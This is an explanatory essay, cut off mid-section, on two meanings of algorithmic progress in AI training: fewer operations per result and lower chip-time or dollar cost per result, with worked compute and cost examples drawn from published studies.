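# Two Meanings of Algorithmic Progress: Learning per Operation and Cost per Unit of Capability

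## What goes into the cost of training a model

When a research team finds a way to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with half as many arithmetic operations, people in the field call this "algorithmic progress". They often use the same term when a team gets its chips to perform the same number of operations twice as fast.

Both teams can now train the same model in about half the chip time, but they have changed different things. Algorithmic progress matters because it is one of the two main ways AI improves. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the other as spending more on computation by training larger models on more data. He defines algorithmic progress as the development of increasingly efficient algorithms, and warns that it could weaken attempts to govern AI by monitoring large computing facilities, since dangerous systems would come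 to need less computing. Efficiency can be measured in arithmetic operations, chip time or money, so the unit must be specified. Converting between these units requires some terms used in accounting for training runs.

### Operations, loss and capability

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. It is usually called a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", because floating point is the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second.

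The number of operations counted in a training run depends on a convention. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, which a chip can do in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts this as two operations because chip makers usually do so in their specifications. Some measuring software counts it as one. Comparing counts that use different conventions can therefore produce a twofold difference that doesn't reflect any improvement.

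A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it uses its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to assign a probability to every token that might come next. Loss is the model's prediction error on held-out data, which is text kept out of training, so a lower loss is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the standard measure, cross-entropy. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, while one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.6.

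Loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters, with ample data, cut the loss by about 5%. They also noted that the constants in their formulas depend on how the text is split into tokens, so comparing two models' losses means little unless both are tested on the same text, split the same way.

Capability is what a model can do, and researchers measure it by scores on tasks. It does not reduce to one number, so anyone who speaks of reaching "the same capability" has to choose the tests first. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think with OLMo 2, an older model of the same size. The newer model scored higher on MATH, a set of mathematics problems (96.2 against 49.2), but lower on PopQA, a test of factual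 knowledge (30.9 against 37.2).

### Counting the operations in a training run

Nobody needs to watch the chips to estimate training compute. In a dense model, one that uses all of its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token. That makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so four more. The result is a rule of thumb:

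training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a general body of text. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, it covered 5.5 trillion tokens. Six times 32 billion times 5.5 trillion is about 1.06 × 10^24 operations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the training compute for Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter model at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 36 times as much.

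The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in a passage. Attention takes more operations as passages get longer. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a full count of operations for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, and attention accounts for about 22% of them. The omission often matters less in larger models. For the Swiss open model Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, while the developers' estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher.

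Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The compute estimate counts only these "active" parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data that applies this estimate to a long list of open models, puts Trinity Large at 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active for any one token, so its estimated training compute is close to that of the much smaller Olmo 3.

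### Peak speed, utilisation and the chip-hour

How long a given number of operations takes, and how much it costs, depends on the chips that perform them. Companies train most large models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Each type of GPU has a peak speed, the number of operations per second it could perform if nothing slowed it down. For 16-bit numbers, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists peaks of 312 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's A100 and 989 trillion for its successor, the H100. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* gives a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion for each GPU in NVIDIA's newer GB200 system.

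Peak speeds come from specification sheets, and real hardware does not always match them. In tests reported in *LLMQ* (2025), a single large matrix multiplication, about the easiest work for a GPU, ran at three quarters of the advertised peak on NVIDIA's L40S. On a cheaper consumer card, it ran at 108% of its advertised peak.

Utilisation, usually abbreviated MFU for "model FLOPs utilisation", is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves in useful operations. The common way of calculating it, which goes back to Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model, is to multiply the tokens each chip processes per second by the operations each token requires, then divide by the chip's peak speed. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is 376 trillion operations per second, or 38% of the peak. *Olmo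 3* gives roughly 41%, probably because its count includes attention.

The word "useful" in that definition excludes repeated work. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. This keeps the chip busy but doesn't advance the training, so the standard calculation leaves it out.

Utilisation stays well below 100%, largely because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips across a network. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for a large language model when the true figure is unknown. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 20% to 33% across the phases of training for its 70-billion-parameter model. It adds that a power cap on the supercomputer put the chips' nominal peak speed out of reach, so these percentages understate how much of the achievable speed was used.

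Throughput, the number of useful operations a chip delivers in an hour, is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation. An H100 running at 41% utilisation delivers about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per hour.

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Cloud companies rent out computing by the chip-hour, and developers often report the size of a run in chip-hours. The initial pretraining of Olmo 3 took 9.5 days on 512 chips and a further 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 chip-hours. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an accounting of the energy used for the same models, puts the pretraining run at about 1.05 million. Such small discrepancies are normal, since people differ on what they count as part of a run. The 6 million chip-hours reported for Apertus, for example, leave out failures and downtime.

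The amount of computing in a chip-hour also depends on the type of chip. The Olmo developers generated some of their training data on AMD chips, and they listed those hours separately for this reason.

The last ingredient is the price per chip-hour. From the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, Olmo 3 occupied a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, or 1.38 million chip-hours. Its developers assumed $2 per chip-hour and arrived at $2.75 million. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports higher prices for mid-October 2026, with transactions at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those rates, the same run on the same chips would cost $3.8 million or $4.9 million.

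Prices for newer chips vary at least as much. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour for NVIDIA's B200 in late November. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) bases its budget on $14.208 an hour for the same chip, from Amazon's price list. A dollar figure for a training run therefore needs a date and a seller, or at least an assumed hourly rate.

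### Kernels, compilers and number formats

The layer of software between a model's mathematical description and the chip largely determines how much of the chip's peak speed a training run gets.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a model's arithmetic on a GPU. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide* introduces kernels with the example of adding two lists of numbers. The programmer writes the instruction for adding one pair, and the GPU runs it for all the pairs in parallel, each in its own thread. Kernels for a large model are much more complicated, and much of the skill in writing them concerns memory. Fetching numbers from a GPU's main memory is slow compared with doing arithmetic on them, so a good kernel fetches a number once and does as much as possible with it. Two kernels that perform the same multiplications and additions can therefore take very different amounts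 of time.

A compiler is software that turns a model's description into kernels and decides how to combine them. Suppose that a model has to multiply two lists of numbers, add a third list and sum the result. Without a compiler, the GPU runs three kernels, and each of the first two writes its output to memory for the next to read back. In an example from PyTorch, the software library that Olmo 3's developers used, the compiler replaces such a sequence with a single kernel. This is called fusion, and it leaves the arithmetic unchanged but avoids writing the intermediate results to main memory. Turnansky (2026), in *Why is pytorch compile so fast?*, puts the gain from PyTorch's compiler at tenfold in the best case. According to vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, compilers also adjust a kernel's settings to the hardware and choose among alternative kernels for matrix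 multiplication.

A number format fixes how many bits the computer uses to store each number. Olmo 3's developers trained with a 16-bit format called BF16. Some newer runs use 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4) for much of the arithmetic. Shorter numbers take up less memory and take less time to move, and recent chips have circuits that process them faster, so the same GPU has a different peak speed for each format. Shorter formats also round more coarsely, because 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 values and 4 bits only 16. Developers who switch to a shorter format have to keep the rounding errors from spoiling the training.

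Multiplying two numbers counts as one operation whether they are 4-bit or 16-bit, which makes utilisation figures harder to compare. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides a run's speed by the chip's peak speed for the format the run uses. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* instead divides the speed of its 4-bit runs by the chip's 16-bit peak, to give a measure of training speed that can be compared with a 16-bit run. The second method gives a 4-bit run a higher figure, which could in principle exceed 100%.

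### Effective compute

Researchers often want to compare training runs from different years that used different methods. Raw operation counts do not help much, because an operation in a well-designed recent run achieves more than one in an older run. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. A newsletter article from Epoch AI derives this factor by plotting capability against operations used, both for an older baseline method and for a new one. If the new method reaches a given capability with a quarter of the operations, its efficiency factor is 4. A run of 10^24 operations with the new method then has an effective compute of 4 × 10^24, which is the number of operations the baseline method would have needed to do equally well. The article adds that a single factor is a simplification, since a new method's advantage may change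 with the size of the run.

Some people call the factor a "compute multiplier". According to the blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used that term several times in interviews.

There is disagreement about what the efficiency factor should include, but not about the multiplication itself. Epoch AI's article includes better training data along with better algorithms, and says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer for that reason. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* offers two ways of splitting up effective compute and takes no position on which is better. The first starts with the operations in a run, while the second starts with the hardware and adds a factor for hardware efficiency. A kernel that runs the same arithmetic twice as fast does not change the efficiency factor under the first split, but doubles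 it under the second.

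## The first meaning: fewer operations for the same result

Operation efficiency compares training methods by how many operations each one needs to reach the same result, which can be a loss or a score on a test of capability:

gain in operation efficiency = operations with the old method ÷ operations with the new method

Researchers often call this ratio the "compute-equivalent gain", and it can serve as the efficiency factor in effective compute. It does not include prices, hours or chip speeds, so running the new method on slower, more expensive chips might cost more than before but would not change the gain.

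Computer scientists have long compared algorithms in a similar way, for example by working out how the number of steps needed to sort a list grows with its length. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explain that this is impractical for neural networks because a network gives approximate answers and nobody has a clear measure of how difficult its problem is. They therefore chose a result that an old model had reached and counted the operations that newer models needed to match it.

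### Matching AlexNet

The old model was AlexNet, an image classifier that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Hernandez and Brown retrained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it put the correct label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained a series of later models, mostly from open-source code, and noted when each one first reached that accuracy. To count the operations each model needed, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

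According to figures OpenAI published with the paper, training AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10^17 operations. EfficientNet, from 2019, took about 6 × 10^15, or 44 times fewer. Efficiency doubled every 16 months on average. Most of the gain came from faster learning, since EfficientNet needed 4 passes over the data and AlexNet needed 90, a 22-fold saving. EfficientNet also used about half as many operations per image. An earlier model, GoogLeNet, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but about 2.6 times as many operations per image, so its total gain was only 4.3-fold.

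The 44-fold gain depends partly on training choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Smoothing the schedule that sets how much a model adjusts its parameters at each step often changed a newer model's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The pace of progress also varied by task. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most of today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times fewer operations.

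Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that institutions usually care about dollars in the end, but they counted operations to isolate the effect of better algorithms. They found that the operations needed to reach a higher level of accuracy on ImageNet, that of a model called ResNet-50, fell tenfold. Meanwhile, entrants in a competition called DAWNBench cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That factor combines better algorithms with faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation. OpenAI's summary of the work also gives these other influences on cost as the reason for not measuring progress in dollars.

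Hernandez and Brown's count also leaves out gains from shorter number formats, higher utilisation and better kernels. They list these omissions among the reasons why 44 could be an underestimate. They seem to have regarded faster kernels as progress that their method missed, a view closer to the second meaning of algorithmic progress than their own definition is.

### A halving time for language models

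Retraining old models is laborious, and the answer depends on which old model is chosen. Researchers can instead estimate the trend from results that developers have already published. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* did this for image classifiers and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to text, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on standard collections of English text, mostly from Wikipedia.

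They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. This one comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never entirely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from real models.

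The formula has no dates in it, so Ho and colleagues added them. They assumed that a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as enlarging the model and the dataset by fixed percentages:

effective N = N × e^(g × years), effective D = D × e^(h × years)

where "years" counts from a reference date. They put these effective sizes into the scaling law in place of the real ones and looked for the values that best fitted all the models at once. If a model from 2020 has a lower loss than a model from 2016 with the same parameters and data, the fit can account for the difference only through g and h.

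The last step converts these rates into operations. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the number of operations needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. The paper's published estimates put g at about 0.06 a year and h at about 0.90, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or just under nine months. After refitting the model many times on resampled data, Ho and colleagues report a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median, the operations needed fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and the interval corresponds to factors of 1.8 to 6.3.

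They tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The ten best versions together gave a similar median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The fit attributes nearly all the progress to using data better and almost none to using parameters better, but this split is unreliable. Resampled fits that gave a higher rate for parameters gave a lower rate for data, so neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero, although their combined effect is. The method also cannot distinguish between algorithms that learn more from each token and datasets with better tokens.

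A more serious objection is to the assumption that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers with more data may also have better or worse methods than their rivals, which would distort the estimated benefit of data. Ho and colleagues estimate β at about 0.04, well below the values from experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed. They divide by β to get the rate of progress, so too small a β makes progress look too fast. Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that they overstate the rate about ninefold, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to around six years.

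Ho and colleagues had noticed that their scaling law was unusually shallow. They suspected this was because most of the models in their data were of a size at which steep and shallow laws give similar predictions. But Ho has since called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Looking for the inventions behind the trend

Ho and colleagues' trend, extrapolated over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, implies that operation efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000. They never observed a gain that large between two models, and they warned against taking the figure literally. If it is right, though, it should be possible to identify the inventions that produced it.

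Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to do this by experiment. They started with ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undoing one improvement at a time to see how many more operations the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 87%, came from changing the point at which the network rescales its intermediate values. A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 67%, and a newer way of encoding the order of the tokens gave 44%. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

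Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a type of network that many language models used before 2017. All the changes together, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, yielded a gain of 7.9, while multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one component at a time can therefore exaggerate how much that component contributed.

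Some improvements are hard to test on a model this small, so the estimates for them come from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total gain was only a factor of 76.

The rest of the gain, they argue, appears only in larger runs. They trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. After subtracting 1.9 for the unavoidable part of the loss, they found that the remainder fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for Transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. The Transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as many to reach 4.4. With these exponents, the gain grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093),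 or about C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

Researchers call this a scale-dependent improvement. A scale-independent improvement saves the same proportion of operations whether the run is small or large. The other changes to the Transformer since 2017 seem to be scale-independent, because undoing four of them together barely altered the slope of the curve.

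The second scale-dependent improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found is a change in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase for a larger model. With ten times as many operations, their formula gives 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. The Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The architecture stays the same, but under the older rule large models get too little data, and the waste increases with their size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the two formulas rather than by training models.

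They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a gain of 352 times, Chinchilla rebalancing gives 3.7 times and everything else gives 2.6 times, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which are used because the gains multiply.

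Ho objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations for Transformers and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs, while an earlier version of the paper reporting them drew conclusions about runs of 10^23. The way gains depend on scale could change over those five orders of magnitude.

The total is fragile. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their ICML 2026 abstract gives 6,930, about twice the figure in the latest version. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as thoroughly as Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap with Transformers. Their conclusion about where the gains came from is more robust, because the two scale-dependent changes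 made up most of the total in all of these tests.

### The same loss or the same score

Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. held fixed the loss, while Hernandez and Brown held fixed the accuracy, which is a measure of capability. The choice between loss and accuracy may not matter much for image classifiers trained on the same photographs, but it does for language models.

Loss is a practical measure because it falls smoothly and registers small improvements, even in models too weak to answer many test questions. But a model tends to predict text best when it resembles the model's training data, so loss is a poor way to compare models whose developers chose different data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, suggests that Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, probably beats Alibaba's much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 and at predicting internet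 spam. Hardly anyone wants a model for those skills, and developers now filter such material out of their training data. Filtering can raise a model's scores on useful tasks while making it worse at predicting the web as a whole.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment to separate the effects of data and model design. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 operations per run. Because the data varied, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7.

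The two measures conflicted in one of their results. At the largest budget, a recipe called NeoX achieved a lower loss on held-out web text than the older GPT-2 recipe but scored lower on the benchmarks, possibly because of noise in the benchmark scores. The choice of tasks also mattered. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the dataset it followed, probably because the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

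Post-training creates a bigger difference. After pretraining, developers teach a model to follow instructions, for example, or to reason at length before it answers. This can greatly improve scores without reducing the loss on ordinary text, and Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded it. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks. Those models also use many more operations when they answer, which a measure of training efficiency doesn't include.

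Estimates that hold task scores fixed and include some post-training are often much higher than those based on loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at 4 to 8 times a year, depending on which family of Llama models serves as the reference and how progress is measured. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the fewest operations to date. Ho's best guess in 2026, for all training including post-training, was about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

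| Source | Result held fixed | Yearly fall in operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Task scores, pretraining only | 1.57 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Task scores | 4 to 8 times |
| MIRI | Task scores, including post-training | 16 to 60 times |
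| Ho's 2026 best guess | Capability, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

These estimates cover different years and model sizes, so the choice between loss and task scores explains only part of the spread. Patel and Han used task scores and still got the lowest figure. They attribute this partly to their small runs and expect that other benchmarks, such as coding, would have given very different numbers.

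Some of the highest figures may also be inflated because they leave out some operations. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's operations makes this look like a more than thirtyfold gain, but the larger model had to be trained first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models for this reason, but developers do not always disclose distillation. Developers can also tailor their training to popular benchmarks, which raises scores more than it improves the model's usefulness. Ho thinks this should lower estimates of progress, though not by very much.

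I think task scores are closer to what people usually want to know, but loss is the safer measure for comparing two algorithms on the same data.

### Operations in the model and operations on the chip

An operation count can mean either the operations that the model's mathematics requires or the operations that the chips execute. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token counts the operations that the mathematics requires.

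The counts differ when training software repeats calculations to save memory. If it repeats the entire forward pass, the chips execute eight operations per parameter for each token: two for the forward pass, two for its repetition and four for the backward pass. If the team later finds enough memory to stop repeating the forward pass, the chips produce the same model with six operations, a quarter fewer. Operation efficiency then improves by a third under the executed count but stays the same under the model count, which excludes the repetition.

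The model count suits the first meaning better because it describes the learning method and does not depend on how much memory a particular chip has. Some attention kernels also finish sooner by repeating calculations, which would look like a step backwards under the executed count but not under the model count. Gundlach and colleagues name FlashAttention, one such kernel, as an advance that saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

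Researchers do not all count the same operations. Hernandez and Brown used software that adds up the operations in each network. Gundlach and colleagues ran a profiler, a tool that records what a program does, on one batch of data and multiplied the result by the number of training steps. Ho and colleagues and Patel and Han used the rule of thumb, which leaves out attention. If a new design eliminated attention's operations without increasing the loss, it would improve operation efficiency, but the improvement would not show up in a study that used the rule of thumb.

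None of these counts depends on the number format. Hernandez and Brown multiply operations per image by the number of images and passes, and Ho and colleagues multiply parameters by tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, whether the numbers have 16 bits or 4.

Switching to 4-bit training can therefore appear to reduce efficiency. If rounding errors made the 4-bit run need 5% more tokens to reach the same loss, it would also need 5% more operations, and the gain would be 0.95. The team might still finish much sooner, because its chips process 4-bit numbers faster.

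### Which scale, and compared with what

The gain from a scale-dependent improvement varies with the amount of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C). If the old method uses C operations, the new one reaches the same result with C / f(C). f(C) is constant for a scale-independent improvement, but for the move from LSTMs to Transformers it keeps rising as C grows, so a figure such as 29 means little without the loss or the budget at which it was measured.

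The direction of the comparison therefore matters. In a 2024 blog post, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho asks whether 2020 algorithms would need more extra compute to match 2024 results than 2024 algorithms would save in matching 2020 results. The two amounts are equal only if the gain does not change with scale, though people often treat them as the same. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer had a 7.9-fold advantage in matching the weaker result and a 29-fold advantage in matching the stronger one.

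Hernandez and Brown ran into this problem when they estimated effective compute. They defined it as how far developers would have had to scale up 2012 methods to reach 2018 capabilities. But they took their efficiency factor from the opposite comparison, in which newer models by 2018 needed 25 times less compute to match AlexNet. They multiplied this by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs and got 7.5 million. They recognised that 25 was probably too low, since scaling up an old method to do something new might take a hundred times more compute, or might not work at all.

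The choice of the old method can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year without changing the design. Operation efficiency rises by about 63% a year if the old method is an LSTM, because larger models benefit more from the Transformer's steeper curve. It doesn't rise at all if the old method is a dense Transformer, because the gain stays at a factor of 2, their estimate for the mixture-of-experts design.

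*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates how much this matters over the whole period, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With training runs growing as they did historically, the total gain was about 21,400-fold, doubling every 7 months. With runs held at 10^18 operations, the gain was 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and most of that came from one change, from LSTMs to Transformers.

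Forethought also argues that even mixture-of-experts designs are scale-dependent. It cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations and another that found a gain of 20 at 10^20. The studies differ on the size of the advantage, but in both it grows as runs get larger. Other improvements may fade at larger scales. Filtering out poor training data, for example, helps small models, which have little capacity to spare, but with enough compute it may be better to keep everything. Patel and Han suspect their own large gain from data would shrink for this reason.

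The measured gain also depends on which developers are compared, because their efficiency differs even in the same year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that improvements shared across the industry increased efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period it covers. Individual developers differed by as much as 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability. Comparing a skilled newcomer with a weak older developer could therefore show a large gain even if the state of the art had not improved.

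It is also unclear whether scale-dependence is a lasting feature of AI research or a product of its recent history. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Researchers may have developed methods that work best in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they might work more on methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

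## The second meaning: a lower cost for the same capability

Cost efficiency compares training methods by how much chip time or money each one needs to reach the same result:

gain in cost efficiency = cost with the old method ÷ cost with the new method

The ratio has the same form as the one for operation efficiency, but a team can improve it without reducing the number of operations, for example by renting cheaper chips.

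### From operations to dollars

Dividing the operations that a run needs by the useful operations that a chip delivers in an hour gives the number of chip-hours. Multiplying that by the price per chip-hour gives the cost:

cost = operations needed × price per chip-hour ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The operations here are those the model's mathematics requires, because utilisation counts only useful work. The peak speed and utilisation must also refer to the same number format.

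Suppose a run needs 10^24 operations and uses H100s, which have a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Utilisation is 40% and a chip-hour costs $2. Each chip's peak is 3.56 × 10^18 operations per hour, and the run gets 40% of that, or 1.42 × 10^18. It therefore takes about 702,000 chip-hours and costs $1.40 million.

These assumptions are typical. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a utilisation of 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) calculates the cost of its experiments using $2 per chip-hour and 400 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the speed in the example. The $2 price is a little low for late 2026. At the $2.74 that EconoTimes reported for October, the run would cost $1.92 million.

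The peak speed is easy to get wrong. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for its computing cluster, lists a 16-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero. According to the page, the peak is half as high without it. Using the higher figure in the formula with the same utilisation would halve the estimated cost of the run.

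Reported utilisation can also be misleading, because customers pay for every hour, including those in which the run is starting up or recovering from a failure. Olmo 3's developers reported about 41% of peak speed during training, but the average over the 977,000 chip-hours that pretraining took was 30%, which is the rate that determines the cost.

Utilisation can also change between stages of a single run. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained on A100s, gives an average utilisation of 21% for pretraining, 14% for a stage with longer passages and 8% for another stage that needed extra data processing. The whole project used about 250,000 chip-hours at €2 each, or €500,000. At that hourly price and these utilisation rates, 10^18 operations cost about €8.50 during pretraining and €22 in the stage with 8% utilisation.

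The formula covers one training run, so it leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the smaller experiments developers use to choose a design. OpenAI used the same limit in its work on AlexNet, and pointed out that the cost of development and the cost of the final run can move in different directions. A method that trains reliably under many settings reduces the experiments needed, while an automated search for a better network design adds more, even if it makes the final run cheaper.

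### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose first that the team in the example adopts a better optimiser and needs only half as many operations. Such a gain is plausible. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online forum post, credits an optimiser called Muon with roughly a twofold improvement. Chip-hours and dollars both fall by half, so the gain is 2 under both meanings of algorithmic progress.

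Now suppose the team keeps its old optimiser but writes a faster kernel, which raises utilisation from 40% to 50%. The model still needs 10^24 operations, but each chip performs 25% more of them per hour.

In the third case, the team goes back to its old kernel and switches from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format. The H100's peak speed doubles, but utilisation falls to 30%. This could happen if matrix multiplications took up two thirds of the original time and now run twice as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The run would then take two thirds of its original time.

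Finally, suppose that the team changes nothing and the rental price falls to $1.50.

| Change | Chip-hours | Cost | Gain in operation efficiency | Gain in cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 702,000 | $1.40 million | – | – |
| Better optimiser | 351,000 | $0.70 million | 2 | 2 |
| Faster kernel | 562,000 | $1.12 million | 1 | 1.25 |
| 8-bit format | 468,000 | $0.94 million | 1 | 1.5 |
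| Lower rental price | 702,000 | $1.05 million | 1 | 1.33 in dollars, 1 in chip-hours |

The table assumes that the 8-bit run reaches the same loss with the same number of tokens. If rounding errors forced the team to train on 5% more tokens, the gain in cost efficiency would fall to 1.43.

Gains in different factors multiply. With the better optimiser, the 8-bit format and the lower price, the run would cost $351,000, a quarter of the original amount. Including the kernel's gain of 1.25 as well would be risky, because a kernel written for 16-bit numbers may not speed up an 8-bit run.

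### One meaning inside the other

Dividing the cost of an old run by the cost of a new one turns the formula into a product of three gains:

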